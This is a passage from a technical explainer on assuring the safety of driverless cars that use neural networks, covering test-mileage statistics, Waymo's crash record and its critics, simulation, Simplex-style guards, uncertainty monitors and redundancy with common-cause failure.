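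new estimate = ½ × previous estimate + ½ × new measurement

If one bad measurement leaves the estimate 3 metres too high, the error shrinks to 1.5 metres after the next image, then 0.75, and after five images it is below 0.1. (This ignores the car's own motion.) But if a cropping mistake makes every measurement 3 metres too high, the estimate settles at 3 metres too high. Feedback corrects brief errors much better than lasting ones, and a coding mistake, a flipped weight, a brittle network and a missing rule all tend to produce lasting ones.

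Errors can also cancel out, so interactions don't always add danger. If one defect delays braking by 2 metres and another makes people seem 2 metres closer than they are, the car stops in the right place. Engineers shouldn't rely on this, because repairing only one of the defects would make the car stop 2 metres too early or too late.

Good field records are also evidence that not every added part makes a machine much more dangerous. Airliners with computerised flight controls have flown safely for decades, and Waymo's cars have a good crash record even though they contain thousands of interacting parts. But a good record mainly covers the versions and conditions that produced it. The A320's record came largely from earlier software, so it could not reveal a weakness introduced with L104.

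The accidents described above are also a biased sample. Investigators write long reports about combinations that caused accidents, but combinations that the remaining defences caught seldom leave any record. The Uber and Qantas cases show that one weakness can disable the defence against another, but not how often this happens.

How much a combination matters depends above all on whether its ingredients are rare. Suppose the example car makes one-hour trips, reloads its network's weights at the start of each, and has 1,000-FIT memory. A flipped bit then stays for half an hour on average, so the chance that one is present when someone steps out is

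10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

With the 0.3 percent failure rate from the example of easy and hard scenes, bit flips would cause about 1.5 failures per billion emergencies. Brittleness alone, at 2 percent, would cause 20 million. Hard scenes triple the danger from bit flips, but it is still negligible compared with the danger from brittleness.

Unlike a random fault, a design fault is present in every car on every trip. A rule that discards an object's past positions, for example, is already in place when an unusual pedestrian appears, so the two do not have to coincide by chance. Engineers looking for dangerous combinations should therefore start with permanent design faults and the common recognition errors that could trigger them, before considering pairs of rare random faults.

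## What testing and road mileage can show about rare failures

Engineers can count the failures of a complete machine without knowing their causes. If a car drives long enough in real traffic, its record will include combinations of faults that nobody thought of. But dangerous failures are supposed to be extremely rare, and it takes a very long record to show that they are.

### How many failure-free hours are enough

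Suppose the example car has driven n hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λn). An engineer with no other information might start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of λ as equally likely. The clean record makes high values less plausible, and the chance of another m hours without a failure is then

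n ÷ (n + m)

When m equals n, this probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only an even chance of another thousand. They give a 1 in 11 chance of another ten thousand.

Engineers usually want an upper limit on the rate. A car that fails at rate r has only a 5 percent chance of a clean record when e^(−rn) = 0.05, or

n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

After that many failure-free hours, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r. The uniform prior gives the same number.

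For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the required failure-free test time, n, is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby use one billion hours, about 115,000 years, which gives only 63 percent confidence. Even with 1,000 copies running day and night, this shorter test would take more than a century.

Two papers from 1993 made this limit widely known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that statistical models of how software improves as people repair it do not remove the need for an enormous amount of testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the even-chance result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

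Human drivers in the United States travel about 80 million miles for every road death. The table applies the same formula to deaths per mile. The last column assumes a fleet that drives 17 million miles a month, roughly the pace of Waymo's robotaxis in spring 2026.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Miles without a death | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| At least as safe as the average driver | 240 million | 14 months |
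| 10 times as safe | 2.4 billion | 12 years |
| 100 times as safe | 24 billion | 118 years |

These are the shortest possible tests, because they assume that nobody dies. With one death the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. A small improvement on human drivers is especially hard to confirm. If a car's true death rate is 20 percent below the human average, a fleet must drive about 5.4 billion miles to have an even chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that it is safer.

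### What makes a test valid

For the formula to apply, Bloomfield and Rushby also require a random sample of the system's operating conditions, equipment that reproduces those conditions, and a reliable way to tell success from failure. A summer of test drives in Phoenix is not a random sample of American driving. If the example car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, there is no collision, so testers will record the failure only if somebody checks the images.

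Test results also predict future reliability only if future operation resembles the tests. The Patriot battery's rounding error grew with running time, so any number of short tests could have missed it. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours also restarts after a software update or the repair of a fault found during testing, because either change creates a different system.

### 97 percent accuracy and one failure in a billion

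The National Academies contrast 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a target error rate of 10⁻⁹, but the first is a share of images and the second is a rate per flight hour. Their summary restates the target as 99.9999999 percent accuracy, which treats it as a share of images too. Comparing the two figures requires knowing how many images the network processes in an hour and how many of its mistakes do harm.

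The example car's network processes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, and hardly any single mistake causes a crash. If every mistake killed someone, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow one mistake in about 10¹⁴ images, and the gap would be far wider than the National Academies suggest. Suppose instead that the car faces a real emergency once in 1,000 hours and that failing to brake in one is fatal. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour then allows one failure in 10,000 emergencies, and 10⁻⁹ allows one in a million. If brittleness makes the car fail in 2 percent of emergencies, as in the earlier example, it misses the easier target by a factor of 200. The size of the gap depends on how often emergencies occur and how often a failure is fatal, so it can't be worked out from the number of nines.

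The 97.0 percent is also a weak measure of a driving network. Each ImageNet image has one of 1,000 labels, many of them dog breeds, and confusing two breeds would not matter for driving. The figure appears to be the top-five accuracy of EfficientNet, a 2019 network, meaning how often the right label was among its five best guesses. Its first guess was right about 84 percent of the time.

The National Academies explain elsewhere in the same report that the tolerable risk depends on the application, so 10⁻⁹ is not a universal requirement. Engineers sort systems into four safety integrity levels, and a traffic light might need the lowest while computerised flight controls need the highest.

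Average performance can hide rare failures. The National Academies find that learned components rely on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events". If one training image in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road, that image hardly affects the average loss or the accuracy score. One possible remedy is a network that reliably signals low confidence so that the car can slow down, but that ability needs testing too. To show that the network's high-confidence answers are wrong less than once in a million, developers need about three million such answers without a mistake. They also need correct labels, because if annotators mislabel one image in a thousand, the test cannot confirm an error rate close to one in a million.

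### Adding confidence in the design

Regulators approve aircraft without 340,000 years of testing because engineers also examine how the systems work. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that after studying the design, engineers are 95 percent confident that it contains no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. The method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the other 5 percent. If c is the engineers' confidence, the chance of m more failure-free hours after a clean test of n hours is

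[c + (1 − c) × e^(−λ(n + m))] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × e^(−λn)]

where λ is whichever failure rate makes the result smallest. A very high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon, so the worst case lies in between.

| Confidence before the test that there is no dangerous fault | Chance of another n hours without failure | Chance of another 10n hours |
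|---|---|---|
| No information (uniform prior) | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 95% | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a well-examined system that has run for n hours without failure is likely to complete 10n more. Most of this assurance comes from the examination. If engineers are justifiably 95 percent confident that the design has no faults, the chance that the system will never fail is at least 95 percent even without a test. If they are overconfident, the prediction is wrong, and a short test will probably not reveal the error.

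Engineers might reach such confidence in the short program that passes brake commands to the actuators. They cannot reach it for a network known to miss pedestrians, because c is then zero. They could instead claim that the network's failure rate is below some small limit, and similar mathematics would apply, but they would need a reason to believe this before the test. They can't get that reason by reading the weights. Most of what they know about a network comes from earlier tests, and they would count that evidence twice if they also included those results in n.

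### Releasing a system in stages

Prior confidence also lets developers release a system gradually, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A system may eventually run for 10⁹ hours, but perhaps only 10⁵ in its first year. With the tenfold gain, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough for that year. If the year passes without a failure, its 10⁵ hours support 10⁶ in the next, and so on. For cars that drive 300 hours a year, that is about 330 cars in the first year, 3,300 in the second and more than a million in the fifth.

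Without prior confidence in the design, the plan is risky because each tenfold step has only a 9 percent chance of passing without a failure. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified confidence in the design.

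They concede his point that early users face a greater estimated risk. The first year's evidence covers only 10⁵ hours of use, so it allows a much higher failure rate than later evidence does. They consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable and falls as experience accumulates. Whether that is a good answer depends on who decides what is tolerable, because early buyers can weigh the risk but pedestrians are exposed to it without having agreed.

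Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The improvement depends on monitoring the fleet after release and on early failures being mild enough to learn from.

### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

Waymo has published the largest record of cars that rely on learned components. The record covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its cars' crashes over that distance with crashes by human drivers.

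Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault.

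| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury rates imply about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Chance can't explain a difference of that size. Errors in the comparison are a more serious possibility, but the reduction would still be about 74 percent without the correction for unreported crashes.

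Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the early part of this record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This makes Waymo's very complete reporting roughly comparable to that of ordinary drivers, though the judgement is subjective. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction in all such crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage.

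Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

### Criticism of the comparison

Several researchers remain unconvinced. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who objects that Waymo controls what it publishes and that its cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The IIHS study has since answered part of the first objection. Waymo's choice of roads for the human figures partly answers the second, but its results still do not extend to faster roads and exclude freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes in 2026.

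Koopman points out that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. This probably lowers the injury rate somewhat. But Waymo also counts injuries outside its cars, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which a Waymo car's own airbag deployed were 95 percent less frequent than for human drivers.

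Cummings argues that safety claims should disclose how much remote workers help. The crash figures reflect the cars and their remote staff together, so they fairly measure the safety of the service but can't show how safe the software would be alone.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is consistent, but it can hide harm caused by a car that stops in a bad place. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. Understanding AI reports that no vehicle hit the Waymo, but an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

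Finally, the average human driver is a modest standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo has no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so it cannot calculate their crash rate in the same way. Beating the average shows that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries on these streets, but not that the cars drive as well as a careful person.

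### What the mileage supports about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Zipper counts two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles and notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes before 2025. One of the two crashes Zipper counts happened in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* states that another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

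The number of fatal crashes up to June 2026 is probably two or three. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, although another could be uncounted if its police report is missing. The analysis does not cover a later death in Dallas, where a car hit a man in August and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

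At the national average of one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.4 deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had two fatal crashes, its true rate could plausibly be from one per 38 million miles to one per 1.1 billion. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have two or fewer about a third of the time over that distance.

Two deaths in 127 million miles are also too few to show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this rate is worse than the human average, but a fleet that matched the average would have two or more deaths in that distance almost half the time.

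Raifman's calculation also compares two different measures. Many fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so the average vehicle is in a fatal crash more often than once in 80 million miles. If a typical fatal crash involves 1.5 vehicles, human-driven cars would have been in about five over Waymo's distance. The chance of two or fewer would then be 12 percent, which is somewhat favourable to Waymo but still inconclusive. Different roads complicate the comparison further, because the national average includes freeways and country roads. Koopman estimates that a clear answer needs about 2 billion miles.

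The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. The automated vehicles had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which suggests a reduction of at least 87 percent even after allowing for chance. Deaths will probably fall too if they mostly come from the same kinds of crash, but they might not if the software has a rare flaw that is harmless in ordinary traffic and causes fatal crashes when triggered.

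### When the software and the places change

All these figures combine years of software versions and a growing service area. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis only in June, and was meanwhile preparing to carry passengers in four more cities and to use a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad release could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that it tests every major release and that splitting up the miles would weaken the statistics.

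Restarting the mileage count with each new release would make deaths harder to assess than injury crashes. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If nobody died in that time, we could conclude only that the death rate was below one per 17 million miles, a limit almost five times the human average. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes, compared with about 34 for Waymo. If a new release doubled Waymo's number to 67, three months of data would be enough to detect the increase. The company could therefore report injury crashes for each major release, but no release will be in use long enough to assess its death rate separately.

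The definition of a reportable crash has also changed. Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes that caused any damage. The new rules exempt some collisions that cause less than $1,000 of damage, so Waymo stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers (Waymo, 2025). Companies must still report crashes with injuries or deployed airbags, so the main results remain comparable over time.

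A combined record can also hide how little evidence there is for rare conditions. Suppose the example car correctly detects 10,000 pedestrians in a row, but only 20 of them in fog. The full record supports a miss rate below 0.03 percent, but the fog detections alone support only a rate below about 14 percent. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates the failure rate separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weights the estimates by how often the conditions occur. Applied to a recent YOLO network, the method revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single combined rate had hidden. It still assumes that the failure rate is constant within each combination, and someone has to choose the conditions.

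The same researchers suggest collecting data in shadow mode, in which a new network processes real camera images but doesn't control the car, so its mistakes endanger nobody. Shadow mode can't show what would have happened next if the network had been in control, but simulators can help with that.

### Simulation and scenario tests

A simulator calculates the movements of the car and everything around it, produces artificial sensor data and feeds it to the driving software. A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, could complete the 3 billion hours needed for the aviation target in about three and a half years, so the number of hours would no longer be the main obstacle.

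Scenario testing saves even more time by skipping uneventful driving. A scenario is a situation with adjustable details, such as a person stepping out from between parked cars at a certain speed and distance. Developers combine the results as follows:

failures per hour = sum over scenarios of (occurrences per hour × chance of failure)

If emergencies occur once in 1,000 hours, a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour allows one failure in 10,000 emergencies, so developers need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Encountering that many emergencies on the road would take about 30 million hours of driving.

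This works only if the list of scenarios is nearly complete. If it covers 99.9 percent of emergencies and the car handles all of those but fails in the rest, the car fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour, ten times the target, despite a perfect score in the simulator. Developers also can't test every combination of details, since eight details with ten values each make 100 million versions of a single scenario. They can sample the details at random, but only if they have road data on how often each occurs.

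The second limit is how realistic the simulation is. Suppose that in one emergency out of 1,000, the simulated pedestrian is easier to see than a real one, and the car fails in exactly those cases on the road. A million simulated successes would not reveal these failures. Developers can look for such errors by recreating recorded encounters in the simulator and checking whether the network gives the same outputs as on the road. But dangerous encounters are rare, so developers have few recordings of them to check against.

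Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other one. This is good evidence that the cars avoid many crashes that kill people now. But the study can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause, because it starts from human ones. Liu estimates that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated cars have accidents or have to hand over control are routine for people, so human crashes are a poor guide to where the software will fail.

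## Guards, redundancy and fallback control

Even after testing, developers cannot limit the network's rate of dangerous errors tightly enough, but they can design the rest of the car so that most of those errors do no harm.

### The dependability and trustworthiness perspectives

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, which they call the dependability perspective, is to place little trust in the network and surround it with guards. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek confidence in the network itself.

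The dependability perspective is attractive because it makes safety depend on something people can check. An engineer can review every line of a short program that compares a distance with a limit, and perhaps prove it correct. The program also stays the same when developers retrain the network, so the evidence for it remains valid. Engineers dealt with commercial software of unknown quality in much the same way before deep learning.

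Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective can reply that a simple guard can stop a car that is about to hit something, but it can't recognise a closed road or slow down because a child may run after a ball. Better perception can prevent accidents in such situations and lets the car react earlier and more gently. Waymo's cars rely heavily on learned components and injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Bloomfield and Rushby object that people who take this approach often fail to realistically assess the harm a failure could do and the confidence needed.

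A design's place on the spectrum between the two depends on how much of the safety claim rests on the network:

dangerous failures per hour = network's dangerous errors per hour × share of them that the guard misses

Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If the guard misses one in 10,000 of the network's dangerous errors, the network can make at most one every 1,000 hours. If the guard misses one in 100, the limit is one every 100,000 hours, and without a guard it is one every 10 million. Engineers have to measure the guard's miss rate on scenes where the network has failed, because those scenes may be harder than average for the guard too.

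### How a guarded system works

The best-known guarded design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It works in five steps:

1. The primary controller proposes an action. In the example car, the camera, network and braking software propose to brake or to keep going.
2. A monitor checks whether the car could still reach safety after that action.
3. A switching rule passes the action on if the answer is yes. Otherwise it gives control to the fallback controller.
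4. The fallback controller, a simple program, brings the car to a safe state, for example by braking to a stop.
5. The car stays in that state until a stated condition allows the primary controller to resume.

The car must switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still keep it safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this requirement as a set of safe states. From every state in the set, the fallback controller has at least one safe action that keeps the car in the set. A car that starts inside the set and always switches in time therefore never leaves it. For braking, the set contains every combination of speed and free distance in which the car can stop within that distance.

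A guard can let the primary controller operate only within the range from which the fallback controller has been proved to recover. If engineers have proved that the fallback controller brings a robot back when it is up to 10 centimetres off its path, the guard must step in at 10 centimetres, even if the robot could recover from 30. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a way to relax this limit by choosing between several fallback controllers during operation. In tests that included a physical robot, this design kept the robot safe despite injected faults. The paper also mentions an alternative, the safety filter, which adjusts the primary controller's command instead of replacing it. Its drawback is chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth.

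### When the guard must act

The latest point at which a braking guard can act depends on the car's speed v, the guard's reaction time t and the braking strength a:

distance needed = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

The table assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, including the time the brakes take to build up pressure. Deceleration is 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one.

| Speed | Distance covered before braking | Total distance, dry road | Total distance, wet road |
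|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 2 m | 8 m | 12 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 4 m | 29 m | 44 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 6 m | 62 m | 96 m |

The example car travels at 20 metres per second. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead, the network has 71 metres, or about three and a half seconds, to respond before the guard must brake. If a person steps out 30 metres ahead, the network has only 1 metre, or a twentieth of a second. The guard therefore has to assess the scene at the same time as the network and brake on its own evidence, because there may be no time to wait for the network to react.

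With a slow sensor, the example car could not stop within 30 metres from the same speed. In the main simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, delivered data only twice a second. Waiting up to half a second for the next measurement would add as much as 10 metres, bringing the total to 39. To stop within 30 metres, the car would have to drive at no more than 17 metres per second, or 38 mph.

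The guard also needs an assumption about the road surface. If it always assumes a wet road, it brakes 15 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one, perhaps just before the network would have slowed the car gently. If it always assumes a dry road, it brakes too late in the rain.

### An aircraft inside a geofence

Conventional software can guard some machines very well. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, a defined part of the airspace. A neural network may fly the aircraft, but the guard needs only the aircraft's position and a list of coordinates.

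Suppose the aircraft flies straight towards the boundary at 15 metres per second. The fallback controller turns it away with a bank angle of 30 degrees. The radius of the turn is

v² ÷ (g × tan 30°) = 15² ÷ (9.8 × 0.577) ≈ 40 metres

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The guard allows half a second for its reaction (7.5 metres) and 5 metres for errors in the measured position. It must therefore take over about 53 metres before the boundary. Wind would require a larger allowance, but engineers can calculate that too.

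The guard enforces only the condition its designers chose. The aircraft could still crash inside the fence, so the ground there has to be empty. The guard also fails if it loses its position signal. Designers can sometimes change the task so that such a simple condition is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track, where it doesn't need the sophisticated perception required to share a road with pedestrians.

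### Guards that have to perceive the road

On an ordinary road, the places a car must not enter are those occupied by people, vehicles and other obstacles. These places change constantly and are not on any map. A guard that takes its list of objects from the network cannot protect a pedestrian the network missed, because that person is not on the list. The guard needs its own perception, which can be conventional software or a second network.

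Conventional software can detect that something is there without identifying it. The guard used by Bansal and colleagues groups lidar measurements into objects by their geometry. It comes with a guarantee that it will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

k × x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, for example, the guarantee covers a child 1.1 metres tall at up to 90 metres, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only at up to 10. To be sure of stopping for that person, the car from the braking table would have to drive at no more than 25 mph.

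Bansal and colleagues tested the guard in a simulator. They recorded a driving network's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present to simulate the network missing it. With the obstacle in its lane, the unguarded car hit it in all ten runs and the guarded car stopped in all ten. With the obstacle just beside the lane, the unguarded car finished all ten runs, but the guarded car finished only one because it kept braking for an obstacle it would not have hit.

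When the guard used the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven of ten runs. In a separate simulator, the guard sent the obstacle's location to the planning software so that the car could drive around it, and this worked in 29 of 39 runs.

Using the network's lane estimate makes the guard less independent of the network. If the estimate is wrong, the guard may place an obstacle ahead in the next lane and merely ease off the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues let the guard use only those network outputs that neither feed into obstacle detection nor depend on it. But the lane estimate and the obstacle detection can still come from the same camera, so glare could spoil both. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge giving up a little robustness for better performance.

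The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and the obstacle is stationary or moving away. The guard might well brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road, but there is no proof that it will stop in time.

Some hazards call for a response other than braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. They mention the contrary view that the cause matters little in the last second, because by then a car can only brake or swerve.

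A second network used as a guard could recognise more hazards and respond earlier. Its task can be easier than the main network's, because it could mark every object with a generous safety box instead of telling cyclists from pedestrians and predicting where each will go. That seems more trustworthy, but Bloomfield and Rushby find it hard to provide evidence that it is. This leaves them with a choice between guards that engineers can assure but that may intervene too crudely, and better guards that nobody can yet assure.

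### A different guard for each small domain

Engineers can make simple guards less crude by building several, each for a small operating domain. For slow traffic, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a forward radar connected to the emergency brakes. On a freeway, the guard could use cameras with conventional image processing to see further ahead, and could slow the car instead of stopping it. Another component recognises the current domain and selects the guard. This component also needs strong assurance, because an error could leave the car with the wrong guard, but telling a freeway from a traffic jam is easier than finding every pedestrian.

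Small domains also help engineers who want to trust the network itself. Herd and colleagues, whose method estimates failure rates separately for each combination of conditions, also give each estimate a measure of uncertainty. For outcomes that are either success or failure, it is typically

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (number of observations + 2)

After 18 encounters with pedestrians in fog at night, the uncertainty is 10 percent, and after 1,998 on clear days it is 0.1 percent. A car could use such figures to drive more slowly in conditions where it has recorded few encounters. However, the number of domains grows quickly as conditions are added. Six conditions with four values each make 4,096 domains, most of which would contain very little data.

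### Uncertainty estimates

A guard's work would be easier if the network's confidence scores showed reliably when it might be wrong, but they are often too high. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Temperature scaling is a simple way to calibrate them. The program divides the network's raw score by a constant before converting it into a confidence. Developers choose the constant using labelled images. With a constant of 2, a raw score of 5 gives a confidence of 92.4 percent instead of 99.3 percent.

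Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. Suppose developers have 1,000 labelled images that were not used to train the network. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label, and they take the 991st smallest result as the limit. For a new image, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the network's confidence is no higher than that limit. If the set is "pedestrian or signpost", the car can slow down as it would for a pedestrian.

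The 99 percent is an average over images like the 1,000 that the developers used. If one image in 100 shows fog, the set could be wrong in every foggy image and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the car encounters fog much more often than it appears in the developers' images. The National Academies note that developers have to calibrate uncertainty for the conditions after release, and that their methods are still ad hoc for complex outputs such as the future paths of several road users.

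If an object detector such as YOLO proposes no box for a person, a guard that checks for low confidence scores has no score to check for that person.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. It might record the values in one of the network's inner layers for every training image. During operation, it would measure the distance between a new image's values and the nearest recorded ones, and raise an alarm if that distance exceeded a limit.

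A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can miss wrong answers and flag correct ones. A street with unusual shop signs may trigger an alarm even though the network detects everyone in it. The network may miss a person under a large umbrella without triggering an alarm, because most of the image is an ordinary street. A monitor that relies on the network's internal activations also shares the network's weaknesses. If the network has learned to ignore a feature, an unusual version of that feature barely changes the activations.

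Developers can't easily test monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, because the tests would need examples of things the developers did not anticipate. A monitor's detection rate on one set of strange images is therefore weak evidence of how well it will detect the strange images that a car encounters. In 2025 the National Academies still listed benchmark data for this task among the field's needs.

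Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions no longer hold. This is useful even if the monitor is imperfect. Software that outputs only a list of objects produces the same empty list when mud covers the camera lens as when there is no pedestrian, although the two situations call for different actions.

### Redundancy and voting

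A redundant system has more than one channel. A channel is a set of parts that can do the job alone, such as a camera with its network or a radar with its software. The rule for combining channels determines which errors become rarer. Suppose each channel misses 2 percent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
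|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 2% | 0.1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Both of two channels | 3.96% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three channels | 0.12% | 0.0003% |

Compared with using a single channel, braking when either of two channels detects someone reduces misses fiftyfold but doubles false alarms. Braking only when both do almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles misses. Adding a third channel and braking when at least two detect someone reduces both misses and false alarms.

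### Common-cause failure

These figures depend on independence. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

A common-cause failure disables several channels for one shared reason. If a share β of each channel's failures has such a cause, the chance p that one channel fails gives

chance that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

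With β at 5 percent and p at 10⁻⁴, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is only 9 × 10⁻⁹. The pair fails about 500 times as often as it would if the channels were independent. A third channel with the same weakness would not help, because the shared causes would disable it too. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make the pair only ten times as reliable, rather than the hundred times expected of independent channels.

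Engineers can measure β roughly. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 5 percent, they need to see one channel fail about 60 times while the other works every time. At one failure per 10,000 demands, that takes about 600,000 demands. Bringing the shared term down to 10⁻⁸ would require β below 0.01 percent, which would take about 300 million demands to confirm. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise consider modest confidence in independence achievable but see no feasible way to confirm full independence.

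Using different kinds of sensor removes some shared causes of failure. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distance correctly. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software faults such as frozen or delayed images can corrupt sensor data before the car combines it. A calibration fault can also make the measured positions wrong while every sensor appears healthy. If a knock turns the roof bar holding the camera and lidar by 1 degree, both sensors place a person 30 metres ahead half a metre to the side of their true position. Voting between the two sensors cannot detect this error because they agree.

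The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes faults from performance limits. Engineers can often remove common causes of hardware and software faults by technical means, such as separate power supplies. However, using different sensor principles can only reduce common causes of poor perception, not eliminate them, because some scenes are difficult for every sensor.

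A guard that may contain no faults at all allows a stronger claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. The chance that the network and the guard both fail is then at most

chance that the network fails × chance that the guard contains a fault

If the network fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are justifiably 99.9 percent confident that the guard is free of faults, the probability that the network fails on a demand and the guard has a fault is 10⁻⁶. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the guard contains a fault doesn't depend on how difficult the scene is. This is a good reason to keep guards simple. But a guard that can't detect someone in heavy rain has a fault in this sense, even if its code is correct.

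### Programs written separately

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote programs from the same specification for a simulated missile-defence system, without discussing the work. The programs were good, and six never failed in a million tests. But in 1,255 of those tests two or more programs failed, about ten times as often as independence would predict.

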